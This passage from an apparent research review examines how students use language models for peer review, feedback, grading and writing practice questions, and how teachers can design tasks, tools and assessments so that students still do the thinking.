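Students use different models and prompts, so their verdicts would not match perfectly. Evidence from another task suggests that mixing models helps a little. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared models' labels for harmful social media posts about American elections with the majority view of human labellers. A majority vote of three models generally agreed with the human majority more than single models did, especially when the three came from different families. Using five models slightly reduced agreement.

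If five students all submit the same model's verdict, and that verdict is right 97% of the time, they will be more accurate than a majority vote of five independent students who are each right 80% of the time. The best current models may well be that accurate on routine text questions. But students also use models to write the questions. Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and gets 30 of the answer keys wrong. A majority vote of the five independent students would reject about 28 of those 30, along with about 56 good questions. If students instead ask the same model to review the questions, it will approve every wrong key where it repeats its mistake. Kelly and colleagues found that mistakes a model made every time accounted for about half of the models' shortfall on easy questions. So a model's average accuracy overstates how well it checks its own work.

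### An AI coach for reviewers

Some platforms use a model to improve students' reviews without writing them. Hansen, Hougaard and colleagues (2025) tested one in *The effects of an AI feedback coach on students' peer feedback quality*, in a teaching course for PhD students at Aarhus University in Denmark. Each student reviewed two classmates' project reports and wrote at least four comments on each. For 20 students, a coach built on OpenAI's models responded under each comment as they typed, while another 26 had no coach. The coach received the comment and the marking criterion but not the report, so it could assess whether a comment sounded helpful but not whether it was true.

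The researchers scored 396 comments from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. Comments written with the coach scored lower on asking questions that would make the author think (an average of 0.09 compared with 0.18) and on keeping to the criteria (1.30 compared with 1.44). They were also about a fifth shorter and harder to read. The other five qualities, including specificity and useful suggestions, did not differ significantly. The coach was linked to worse reviews while students had it, whereas reviews on RiPPLE got worse when the rule-based prompts were removed.

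The evidence is weaker than it first looks because the researchers did not assign students at random, and their figures for the two quality scores only fit a test that counted every comment as a separate observation. Comments by one student tend to be alike, so 396 comments from 46 students provide much less information than 396 independent comments would. The difference in length was larger, at about half a standard deviation.

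The next group, of 62 students, all had the coach and described the experience. "I merely write until the AI accepts it," one wrote. Another sometimes stopped as soon as the coach displayed "Good Feedback". Hansen and colleagues call this overreliance, because these students put the coach's approval above their own judgement. Others said the coach pushed them to write another sentence or add examples. Opinions were almost evenly split, with 25 positive and 24 negative. Writing for approval would explain the shorter comments, though the researchers scored comments from a different group of students. It might also explain the missing questions, because the company's published guidelines for the coach don't mention asking any.

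Students can also ignore such help. In the RiPPLE study that Greisel and colleagues include, a model commented on each draft review before the student submitted it, but students revised the review in only 9% of 7,670 cases. The researchers suggest this was because the course mainly gave credit for effort and the interface made revising awkward. The length of the comments may also have discouraged revision. They averaged 302 words, while reviews on RiPPLE had averaged 25 words even after improvements in earlier years. Only 2.7% of the model's suggestions concerned the accuracy of the subject matter, so they would rarely have alerted a reviewer to a wrong answer key the reviewer had missed.

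The 91% of cases without a revision include some reviews that needed no change. Still, neither tool reliably got students to look at their reviews again. At Aarhus, some students stopped when the coach approved, and on RiPPLE, most submitted what they already had.

### A model in place of a classmate

Other experiments have replaced classmates' feedback with a model's and examined the effect on the author's work. In spring 2025, Carnegie Mellon's Eberly Center compared four arrangements among 424 students in 28 first-year writing courses (*Impacts of Generative AI as a "Feedback Partner" on Students' Writing*). In some courses, students exchanged reviews with two classmates. In the rest, they got feedback from Microsoft's Copilot, which could comment on a draft but not rewrite it. Some of the Copilot students also reviewed two sample papers, and others revised their opening paragraphs and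 sent them back for more comments. All students then revised without AI.

Drafts improved in every group. Only the students who got a further round of Copilot's comments improved significantly more than those who got peer review, but they had also done an extra revision, and that practice may have helped as much as the feedback.

Reviewing the sample papers made no difference to how much students improved. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers learn from reviewing, but the test was small. Students reviewed only two papers, by strangers, and the researchers assessed each student's next draft of their own paper, not their skill at judging other people's work. The centre also assigned whole courses to each arrangement, so differences between courses could have hidden a small effect.

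Students valued their classmates' feedback more than Copilot's. They said they used about 70% of it, compared with 63% of Copilot's, and more of them found their classmates' feedback useful for seeing how a reader understood their work.

Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled comparison at the University of Zurich, reported in *Teacher, peer, or AI?*. They randomly assigned 90 students to get feedback on an assignment from a teacher, a classmate or a version of GPT-4 that had the course materials and marking criteria. Every student reviewed a classmate's work first, so all the groups had the same chance to learn from reviewing. The students did not know where their feedback came from. About a fifth of them admitted using AI for minor help with their reviews, such as grammar.

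After students revised their work, the quality of argument averaged 3.04 out of 4 with teacher feedback and 2.59 with GPT-4 feedback, a gap of 0.82 SD. Peer feedback fell between the two. On formal matters such as referencing, peer and teacher feedback helped equally, and GPT-4 feedback helped less. The coverage and correctness of the content did not differ by type of feedback. Students rated GPT-4's feedback as much fairer than the teachers' (8.5 compared with 6.7 out of 10), so students who choose feedback by how fair it seems could choose the kind that helps them least. Teachers spent about half an hour on each assignment, which few can do for a large class. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

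In an experiment by Ates, feedback from GPT-5 improved students' drafts more than peer feedback did, but the students who received it did not later write better arguments on their own than the peer feedback group. Ates randomly assigned 48 course sections, with 1,176 first-year science students at four universities, to different kinds of feedback on short scientific arguments, which coders scored from 4 to 16. Scores rose by 3.41 points between drafts with GPT-5's feedback and by 2.84 with peer feedback. On a later supervised task without AI, the GPT-5 group averaged 11.46 and the peer group 11.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A group that assessed their own drafts and then received both peer and GPT-5 feedback did best on that task (12.88), though these students also did more work.

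In one of the studies that Greisel and colleagues present, some of the 186 trainee teachers reviewed classmates' work alone, some reviewed it with GPT-4o's help in one of two ways, and some did no reviewing and only received GPT-4o's feedback on their own work. The groups did about equally well when they later analysed a new classroom case. But each group had fewer than 40 students, so the study could easily have missed a modest loss from not reviewing.

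Together, these experiments suggest that a current model can give an author feedback about as useful as a classmate's. Most of them measured the author's work, so they provide much less evidence about what happens to students who stop reviewing.

### How closely do models' grades match teachers'?

Models now grade school exam answers about as consistently as trained examiners do. In June 2026, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, tested models on 32,534 answers to practice papers for GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Two examiners had marked each answer independently. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

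κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two markers) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 when the marks are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance. The formula squares the difference between marks, so a four-mark difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark difference.

| Subject | Agreement between the two examiners | Best model's average agreement with them |
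|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Sciences | 0.69 | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other by giving a mark between theirs. If the examiners give an essay 18 and 22 and the model gives it 20, the model is two marks from each, while the examiners are four marks apart.

The models achieved these strong results with a one-line instruction and little or no reasoning. The results may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the table shows the best of many models in each subject and the English result is based on only eight questions. Fox and colleagues also work for Medly AI, and the answers came from the company's own mock exams.

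Models agree with human markers less reliably in other studies. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5's marks had a concordance of 0.81 with a human marker's, where 1 would mean identical marks. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) summarises classroom results that range from no significant correlation with human scores, in a pilot with 191 students, to high correlation in several courses that used structured rubrics.

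Advanced work seems harder for models to grade. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a model's grades with those of graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants. The graduates and undergraduates agreed with each other on the quality of a solution 87% of the time, but the model agreed with the graduates only 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On one late part of a problem that built on earlier parts, its agreement with either group fell to 33%. The model often found the same mistakes as the assistants but penalised them more heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the teacher's solution. A student who used this model's verdict in a review could tell a classmate that a correct and original proof was poor.

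The wording of the request also matters, and students word it differently. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on two computer science exams. When a short instruction to act as a strict grader was added, 14 of them had an average error of at least 8 points, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Further training on about 3,900 graded answers almost removed the problem for five small models, but students do not have graded answers to train on.

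Averaging reviewers' marks can also leave some errors in place. If one human reviewer is harsh and another lenient, their average mark may be about right. Fox and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked English essays more harshly than the examiners, while others, such as GPT-5.5, were close to neutral. If five reviewers all use a harsh model, their average will be harsh too, and a student whose reviewers used a neutral model will get a better mark for the same essay. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised a similar concern in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, after having Grok and GPT grade 180 graduate reading reports. They concluded that models could save teachers work, but that using them indiscriminately might be systematically unfair.

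### What the teacher can check

Teachers can't review everything, so the usual safeguard is to spot-check a few questions or reviews. According to Khosravi and colleagues, even random spot-checks can make reviewers more diligent. Software can also choose what to check by looking for questions with split verdicts or many downvotes, or for odd patterns in students' answers.

When reviewers use the same model, their verdicts may never differ, so students' answer patterns are a more useful signal of a bad question than disagreement among reviewers. One example is a low discrimination index, which is the share of strong students who get a question right minus the share of weak students who do. Suppose the question about the thrown ball reaches the class with "zero" marked as correct. If 20% of the strongest third of the class choose "zero", along with 65% of the middle third and 80% of the weakest,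 most of the class agrees with the question's author, and PeerWise would not alert anyone. But the index is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, and a clearly negative value usually means that the key is wrong. This method needs many answers, so some classmates will already have studied the wrong key by the time the error is found. It also fails if students paste the practice questions into a model.

Teachers still need random checks to find errors that leave no trace. If 20 of 200 approved questions have wrong answer keys, a teacher who checks 20 at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one, but will find only two on average. The teacher will usually learn that the bank has a problem, but most of the wrong keys will remain in it.

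Calibration items are pieces of work whose correct grade the teacher already knows. Students can grade them for practice and compare their grades with an expert's, and the platform can use the results to estimate how reliable each reviewer is. This avoids relying on agreement between students, and it identifies reviewers who share a misconception. But it does not show whether the student or a model did the grading. A careful student who is right 80% of the time gets about eight of ten calibration items right, while a student who pastes them into a model that is right 90% of the time gets about nine, so the platform gives the second student's grades more weight.

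Teachers can make this harder by including items that depend on the course, such as a week 4 Python question that is correct but uses a method not taught until week 9. They can also look for students who make the same mistakes, but some will do so by coincidence. Two independent students who are each right 80% of the time have about a 2% chance of giving the same verdict on all ten items, so in a class of 100, about 100 pairs would match. Matching verdicts are a reason to count two reviews as one, but they aren't evidence of misconduct.

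Teacher approval before release is the strictest safeguard. *Creating Practice Test Items With Generative AI* (Kennedy, Cummings-Turner and Sanna, 2026) describes a first-year pharmacy course in which students and the instructor used AI to make practice questions. Faculty reviewed all 425 and found three that were wrong. Of the 50 students who answered a survey, 70% agreed that a professor should review AI-made material before anyone uses it. At two minutes a question, which is a guess, that review would take about 14 hours. This may be worthwhile for a question bank that a course will reuse for years, but it is hard to justify for questions students write every week.

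Student reviews can help staff check questions faster. Khosravi and colleagues describe a system called Questionable, in which students comment on each question and staff read the comments to decide whether to use or change it. Khosravi and colleagues also suggested that students could check whether content is correct while AI checks whether it is readable. Models have since become much better at checking correctness, but this division still gives students the part that requires knowing the subject, and gives the teacher comments that a model did not write. Staff also have to make the final decision themselves, because asking the same model to approve a question would only repeat its earlier assessment.

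## How can a task or tool be designed so that students still do the thinking?

Teachers spot-check questions and reviews after students have finished them. Changing the task or the tool can influence students earlier, while they are deciding how much of the work to give to an LLM.

The best-known evidence that such changes matter comes from school mathematics. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani et al. assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to three practice groups. One used only their usual materials, another also had an open chatbot running GPT-4, and the third also had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and followed teachers' instructions on how to explain the material. Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot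 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

The tutor version prevented the harm, but students learned no more from it than from ordinary practice, even though their practice scores had more than doubled. Bastani et al. both withheld answers and added the teachers' knowledge, so the trial can't show which change protected the students. A tool can also withhold the answer to a maths problem, but there is no single answer to withhold when students write an essay or a practice question, so the teacher has to decide which parts of the work they must do themselves.

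### The student drafts first and the model responds

The simplest design puts the student's work before the model's. Pozdniakov, Brazil and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Co-Creation*, studied a version of this design on RiPPLE between July 2023 and June 2024. Students in introductory courses, such as economics and information systems, wrote multiple-choice questions as part of work worth 10% of their grade. After filling in every part of a question, they could press a button for comments from GPT-3.5. The comments were about 180 words long and usually listed three strengths and three suggestions, such as reconsidering an "All of the above" option that could give away the answer. The student then assessed the question and submitted it.

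Of students' 3,324 ratings of the comments, 79% were positive and 9% negative. The researchers also analysed logs of what students did after 919 requests. In 65% of sessions, students assessed their work without first editing the question, and they rarely changed it afterwards. When they did edit first, they usually reworked the question text (16% of sessions) or the options (12%).

A student who ignores the comments has not overrelied on them. Some of these questions may have needed no change, and some of the advice was poor. Of the students' 123 critical remarks, 31 were about inaccurate feedback and 26 about redundant feedback, such as suggestions to do what the author had already done. Pozdniakov and colleagues also note that students mostly asked for help when they thought they had finished. But a student who wrote a weak question and moved on got little from the design except praise.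 In a 2024 experiment by Singh et al., summarised by Pozdniakov and colleagues, students who had AI help with their explanations wrote no better ones than students who had none.

A more basic weakness of the design is that the button cannot detect who wrote the draft. The logs start only after the feedback arrives, so a student who pasted in a question from ChatGPT would look the same in them as one who spent an hour writing one.

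The RiPPLE ratings also show why a teacher shouldn't choose a tool by how much students like its comments or how good the comments look. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked 10,235 code submissions from a large introductory programming course to see whether students acted on an AI tutor's feedback and did so correctly. Two tutors used in different semesters differed substantially on these measures, but ratings of the feedback's teaching quality did not capture the difference.

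### The model criticises but does not write

A teacher can also limit what the model produces. In *Incorporating generative AI into a writing-intensive undergraduate course without off-loading learning* (2025), Tate, Harnick-Shapiro and colleagues describe PapyrusAI, a tool they built at the University of California, Irvine, for an upper-division engineering writing course. It runs on GPT-4o, with instructions to ask students questions and not simply write the text. Students see the starting prompt, so they can learn what a good request looks like. The tool has no button for accepting a suggestion, so students have to move any text they want to use into their own document.

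Teachers can use the same principle to decide what students may use a model for. If students are learning to write outlines, Tate and colleagues would have them write their own and let the model comment. They would let students draft with a model only when the draft's accuracy does not matter or the student can check it. For example, a student might have the model summarise an article and then compare the summary with the original.

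Tate and colleagues observed classes and interviewed instructors and students over the 2023–24 academic year, but did not measure learning. Some students found that getting anything useful from PapyrusAI took too much effort, so they went back to ChatGPT, which would write for them. One proficient writer saw PapyrusAI as "extra button pushings". Weaker writers gained less than the researchers had expected, because they did not know what was wrong with their writing and could not ask about it. Some students with limited English deferred to the model because it sounded more sophisticated than they did.

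Tutors in other subjects work in a similar way. Macro Buddy, a tutor for a macroeconomics course, relies only on the instructor's materials, according to its makers' account in Fortune (2026). If a student asks why lower prices might increase spending, it may reply by asking what happens to people's purchasing power when prices fall.

Students may not use a tutor that coaches them instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils practised maths with Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set up this way. Pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, much the same as from Khan Academy practice without AI, and few made substantial use of the tutor.

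AI help may work better when the practice itself leads students to use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a maths exercise in which students aimed for three correct answers in a row. This rule alone did not improve later test results. The most encouraging results came from combining it with AI help that students could use to work through their mistakes, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly limited to the material students had practised.

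A chatbot that critiques students' work should also avoid flattering them. In a 2026 experiment by Bo et al., beginners in machine learning did much better with a less flattering version of a chatbot, and most did not notice the difference between the two versions. Asking a model to name the three weakest points of a question should get a more useful answer than asking "Is my question good?", which invites praise.

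Preventing a tool from writing for students does not guarantee that they learn. In Ates's trial, GPT-5 identified weaknesses and asked questions but did not rewrite the work. Students who simply received its comments later did no better on their own than those who had only peer feedback. The groups that did better had to judge their own drafts before they saw the comments.

### Separate help for finding ideas and for refining

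Students need different help at different stages of writing. They may need help finding a topic early on and help spotting ambiguous sentences later. Pozdniakov and colleagues recommend separate prompts and screens for the two stages, so that help with ideas does not turn into a finished draft and comments on a draft do not replace the student's idea. PapyrusAI comes close to this, with separate prompts for planning, drafting, revising and presenting, which instructors can turn on or off for each assignment.

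The main advantage is that the teacher can remove help that would defeat the purpose of a task. If students are supposed to work out what their classmates misunderstand, the teacher can turn off help with ideas and keep comments about wording. In an essay course that teaches style, the teacher might do the opposite.

It matters that students think before they see a model's suggestion, because a first suggestion is hard to forget. Tate and colleagues advise students to "think first", since they already know what interests them and what the class has emphasised, and they tend to stick with the direction a model gives them. One student in a hint-writing experiment said that GPT-4 "pigeonholes me" into covering everything in its hint, whether it was right or wrong.

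No experiment described here has compared separate help with a single all-purpose chatbot, so the case for this design is mostly practical. A class that gets its ideas from one model could also fill a shared question bank with near-duplicates. When students are looking for ideas, a tool could instead ask which homework problem they got wrong and why, since their own mistakes are likely to vary more than a model's suggestions. A student who wants a complete question can still get one elsewhere.

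### Limited access

A teacher or tool can limit when students get help or how many times they can ask for it. In the best test of a time limit, students who had to wait for help scored lower than those who didn't. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results to use only a textbook, a textbook with an AI tutor that unlocked after 10 minutes of reading, or both from the start. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it throughout scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. If the two groups with the tutor were equal in size, unrestricted access raised scores by about 0.34 SD over the textbook alone, and delayed access by about 0.13 SD.

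Fischer and colleagues call this surprising, since the delay was meant to make students read for themselves. As the title of their paper suggests, having the tutor did not reduce how much students read. A student who gets stuck in the second minute may benefit more from an explanation then than from one in the eleventh. The result may not apply to writing tasks, where a model can do the whole task and unlimited access puts more of a student's learning at risk.

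There is less evidence for writing. The pilot by Christenson and colleagues found signs that limits help students feel that an essay is theirs, but it was too small to support firm conclusions. Students can also easily get around limits at home by opening another chatbot.

### A decision before the advice appears

Students can wait out a delay without doing anything. A stricter design shows the model's judgement only after the student has committed to one. A student reviewing a problem, for example, would have to solve it and mark the answer key right or wrong before seeing the model's judgement. The student can then compare the two, and the teacher has a record of whether the student changed a right answer to a wrong one, which the finished review would not show.

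The trial by Ates comes closest to testing this. Over ten weeks, first-year science students went through three rounds of writing a 350–500 word argument, getting feedback and revising it. The "reflective" group judged its own drafts against the marking criteria before GPT-5 commented. The "hybrid" group judged its drafts, received feedback from two classmates and then from GPT-5, and wrote a 100–150 word memo on which suggestions it had accepted, rejected or changed. About two weeks after the final round, students completed a last task under supervision, without AI.

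| Feedback on drafts | Gain from draft to revision (points) | Test of course concepts (SD) | Later argument without AI (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classmates | 2.84 | −0.08 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 11.46 |
| Own judgement, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 0.19 | 12.61 |
| Own judgement, two classmates, GPT-5 and a memo | 4.31 | 0.26 | 12.88 |

On the later task, students who assessed their own drafts first outscored those who went straight to GPT-5 for comments by 1.15 points (0.39 SD). Adding classmates' feedback and the memo produced no further statistically significant gain. Self-assessment may therefore account for most of the benefit, which is encouraging because it takes the least effort of the extra steps. On the test of course concepts, only the hybrid group scored significantly higher than the group that went straight to GPT-5.

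Students in the reflective group told interviewers that judging their own draft helped them compare the AI's comments with their own view instead of treating them as an answer key. In an exploratory analysis, the disadvantage of going straight to GPT-5 was greater for students who started the course less skilled at using feedback.

However, the students who judged their drafts also spent more time working, which could explain some or all of the difference. A fairer test would give the direct group another exercise of the same length. The trial also leaves unclear what happens when students have a model write their self-assessment.

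Other attempts to make students reflect have done less well. In *Effects of Technological Interventions for Self-regulation* (2022), Lahza, Khosravi and Demartini randomly assigned 797 students who were writing learning material to get prompts for planning, monitoring their progress, assessing their work, all three or none. With the prompts, writing took longer and was harder, students did not like them, and the quality of the material improved little, if at all. The checklist that Darvishi and colleagues gave reviewers on RiPPLE was also at best a partial substitute for automated prompts.

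The difference may be that Ates's students soon had something to check their judgement against, whereas a prompt to "plan your question" can feel like a form to fill in. This is a guess, since the studies also differed in task, length and measure of success. Tate and colleagues also saw a drawback to too much reflection, as some students avoided PapyrusAI because they then had to write about how they had used it.

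### Finding the faults in AI-made questions

In the last design, the model writes and the student has to find the errors. Teachers could start with questions like the one about disk operations that ChatGPT wrote for Witsken and colleagues, which had no correct option. A student has to solve the problem to find the fault.

Direct evidence on this design is scarce. The closest experiment is in *Bridging Learnersourcing and AI* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2023), which studied 72 master's students in an online data visualisation course at the University of Michigan. In each of two weeks, students saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a programming assignment they had just done, and had to write a hint for someone who had made the mistakes in the incorrect one. Half of them first saw a hint from GPT-4, with a warning that it could be wrong or incomplete, and had to check and rewrite it.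 The groups swapped in the second week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of GPT-4's hint (1 to 7) | 6 | 4 |
| Quality of students' hints, written alone | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Quality of students' hints, starting from GPT-4's | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Students who identified every mistake, alone | 48% | 19% |
| Students who identified every mistake, starting from GPT-4's | 66% | 25% |

Students who started from GPT-4's hint wrote slightly better hints in both weeks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their hints tended to be about as good as the one they had been given. GPT-4 identified every mistake in week 1 but missed at least one in week 2. Despite the warning, only a quarter of the students who had GPT-4's hint in week 2 found all the mistakes. That hint also contained distracting extra detail, and 54% of the students who started from it included unnecessary information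 in their own, compared with 33% of those who wrote alone.

This is discouraging for fault-finding, although the conditions did not favour it. Students got full marks for submitting any hint, however poor, and spent only about five to nine minutes on it. After the second week, 96% found the exercise at least somewhat helpful for thinking critically about GPT-4's answers, though this doesn't show that they got better at finding its mistakes. When Singh and colleagues asked which version they preferred, 55% chose the one with GPT-4's hint. Several of the others wanted to investigate the mistakes alone first. The researchers suggest giving the model's hint afterwards, as a second opinion.

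A fault-finding task needs both good and faulty questions, or students can get every one right by calling them all faulty. Engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's experiment accepted 8% of wrong solutions but rejected 21% of correct ones. At those rates, students checking ten questions, three of them faulty, would flag about 2.8 of the faulty ones and 1.5 of the good ones, so about a third of their complaints would be mistaken. Asking for a worked solution with every complaint would show which were justified.

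Suitable examples of model errors are also getting harder to find. Tate and colleagues noticed that as models improved during the year, students became less likely to come across an obvious falsehood by themselves, so instructors had to prepare examples. A teacher can save questions that fail review and use them with next year's class. Students are likely to miss a plausible but wrong answer key or a question that goes beyond what the course has taught, so these are more useful examples than obvious errors.

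### Two trials of AI in whole courses

Real courses usually combine these designs, and two recent trials had opposite results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (October 2026) randomly gave some course sections at an American university a GPT-4o tutor with access to the course materials. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity in the online learning system by 0.90 SD.

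Most instructors left the tutor in a mode that answered questions directly, which looks like the open chatbot in the Turkish trial. Use of the tutor can't explain all the harm, though, because only a minority of students with access used it, and each of them would have had to lose more than 0.74 SD to account for it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues suspect that introducing an official tutor also encouraged students to use other AI tools. If so, even a well-designed tutor could do harm if students take it as a sign that letting AI do the work is acceptable.

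In the other trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own AI support. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start immediately and which would wait a term. They compared exam scores with those from earlier years, counting only supervised exams taken without AI. Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59, while student engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably.

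In the study by Li, Bray and colleagues, instructors had to do more than allow ChatGPT for homework. Some built practice tutors, some had students question AI-simulated clients, and most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. That requirement fits the evidence for having students draft and judge before they use AI. But the average class combined about three uses of AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not tell which designs worked. The instructors were also volunteers with technical support and regular meetings, so a teacher working alone might do less well.

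Building such a tool is harder than writing a rule for it. One instructor said, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details". Another instructor never used the planned AI tools because their answers were not accurate enough and there was no time to improve them. The main analysis left out that class and another whose students had not learned enough about the tool, but including both gave similar results.

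### One assignment, rebuilt

Suppose a physics teacher has always set this task: "Write a multiple-choice question on motion, with four options and an explanation." A student can paste that sentence into a model and submit the result a minute later. A revised task asks for the same product but breaks the work into six steps, which a student called Dan might complete as follows.

In class, on paper and without AI, Dan drafts a question: "A car going at 10 m/s can stop in 8 m. How far does it need to stop from 20 m/s?" At a constant rate of slowing, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance, and the correct answer is 32 m. His wrong options are 16 m, 8 m and 64 m.

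A task can ask students to predict their classmates' errors. Next to each distractor, Dan writes the mistake that leads to it and how many classmates he expects to choose it. Someone who thinks braking distance doubles when speed doubles will choose 16 m, and someone who thinks the same brakes always need the same distance will choose 8 m. He can't name a mistake that leads to 64 m, which shows that he had just picked a big number.

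Dan judges his draft before asking for help. He solves the question again, writes down how sure he is of the answer key, and names the 64 m option as the weakest part. This step has the best evidence behind it, from Ates's reflective group.

**Seek criticism.** Dan now gives the question to a model, with the teacher's standard instruction to list three faults and rewrite nothing. The instruction also states the level of the course and what it has covered so far. Suppose the model makes these points:

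- 64 m is not a believable mistake.
- "Stop" could include the distance the car travels before the driver reacts, which would change the answer.
- The explanation would be shorter if it used kinetic energy.

Dan writes a memo of about 100 words that accepts or rejects each point and gives his reasons. He accepts the first, which he already suspected. When he tries the question on his lab partner, she answers 24 m because she worked out how much further the car goes and forgot to add the original 8 m. Dan uses 24 m as his new distractor. He also accepts the second point and rewrites the stem to say that the car slows at the same rate both times and that the distances count only braking. He rejects the third because the class won't reach energy for another three weeks.

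**Compare with the class.** After classmates have answered, Dan looks at his predictions again. The numbers here are invented:

| Option | Mistake behind it | Dan's prediction | Classmates' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 m | None (correct) | 50% | 38% |
| 16 m | Distance doubles when speed doubles | 30% | 44% |
| 24 m | Gives the extra distance, not the total | 15% | 12% |
| 8 m | Same brakes, same distance | 5% | 6% |

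Dan underestimated how many classmates would double the distance, and he adds a sentence for them to his explanation. A model could have guessed the mistakes, but it could not have known how this class would answer.

No study has tested the whole sequence. The judging and the memo come from Ates's trial, where the memo was part of a package that did not clearly work better than judging alone. Predicting errors is based on the argument in the 2019 paper on RiPPLE that writing distractors makes students analyse misconceptions. Outside class, Dan could still have a model write his memo, since it can easily generate plausible reasons for rejecting a suggestion. A teacher could ask him to explain one of his decisions in person. The teacher would also have to give marks for the reasons, or students will rush them.

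The sequence might add 40 minutes (a guess) to a task that took Bates's physics students one to two hours. Given how students reacted to Lahza and colleagues' prompts, a teacher should probably ask for fewer questions in exchange. If there isn't time for all six steps, a teacher can drop the memo first but should keep the draft in class and the judgement before the criticism.

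## Which assessment practices and rules limit overreliance?

Dan's teacher controlled his use of AI in two ways. In class, Dan drafted his braking question on paper without a model, so the draft depended on what he could do himself. At home, he could ask a model for criticism, but the teacher told him to have it list faults and rewrite nothing. That instruction works only if Dan follows it, which only he can know, and a student who ignores it may get a better mark.

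Universities rely heavily on such instructions. In 2026, England's university regulator and Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, consulted more than 300 students and staff. Their report, *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026), concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge that the work should test. Universities usually can't prove whether a student kept to the rules. A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT, 2026) reported that models can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in its undergraduate courses, including proofs and code.

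Students told Wonkhe that they use AI differently when they expect someone to check what they know, so checks may prevent overreliance as well as expose it. The table gives guesses at the extra staff time that five kinds of check would take in a class of 200, compared with marking a take-home essay.

| Practice | What happens | Extra work | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised writing | Students write in a room without AI instead of at home | Five invigilators for two hours | 10 |
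| Oral questioning | A teacher asks each student about the work they submitted | 12 minutes per student | 40 |
| Unaided test on student-made content | Students answer altered versions of the class's own questions | Two hours of preparation, with software doing the marking | 2 |
| Marks for judging and revising | Students earn marks for the reasons behind their changes | 4 minutes per student | 13 |
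| Process evidence | A teacher reads drafts, notes or version histories | 5 minutes per student | 17 |

### Supervised writing

The Office for Students and Advance HE think that secure assessment, designed to prevent students from using AI, will often be the most effective kind. It includes closed-book exams, presentations and practical tests. It can be short, since a student can write one paragraph or one multiple-choice question in class, as Dan did.

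Many university exams are unsupervised. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*, the think tank Policy Exchange sent freedom of information requests to 120 British universities in 2024. It found that 78% used remote online exams that counted toward students' marks, but only 10% supervised all of them online. Some universities use "lockdown" browsers, which block other programs during a test. The MIT committee found the current ones buggy and too much like surveillance, and for now it prefers supervised in-person exams.

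Supervision reliably keeps AI out of students' answers, but there is less evidence that it makes them rely on AI less during the rest of the course. That evidence is mostly students' own accounts and the economic model by Contractor and Reyes, in which an exam makes knowledge more valuable. A student could still delegate every assignment to AI, study hard in the last two weeks and pass.

*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends combining take-home assignments with supervised writing so that teachers can compare the two. Suppose a student gets 80 for an essay written at home and 58 for one written in class. If the class averaged 15 points lower on the supervised essay, which nobody had time to revise, the student's 22-point drop is only 7 points larger than average. That is a reason to talk to the student about the take-home essay, but it doesn't prove who wrote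 it.

Time limits affect some students more than others. Anxious students may freeze even when they know the material, and students writing in a second language lose time they would otherwise have spent on wording. Disabled students may need extra time, a quiet room or a computer, all of which add to the ten hours in the table. Several short tests are easier on students than one long exam, because one bad day affects less of the grade. But neither tests whether a student can find sources, develop an argument over three weeks or rewrite a weak draft.

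### Questions about submitted work

A short conversation can test the thinking behind work done at home. A teacher might ask Dan why he dropped the 64 m option, or how the correct answer would change if the road were wet and the car slowed at half the rate. The stopping distance would double, from 32 m to 64 m. A student who understood the question could work this out in a minute, but one who had pasted it in would probably struggle.

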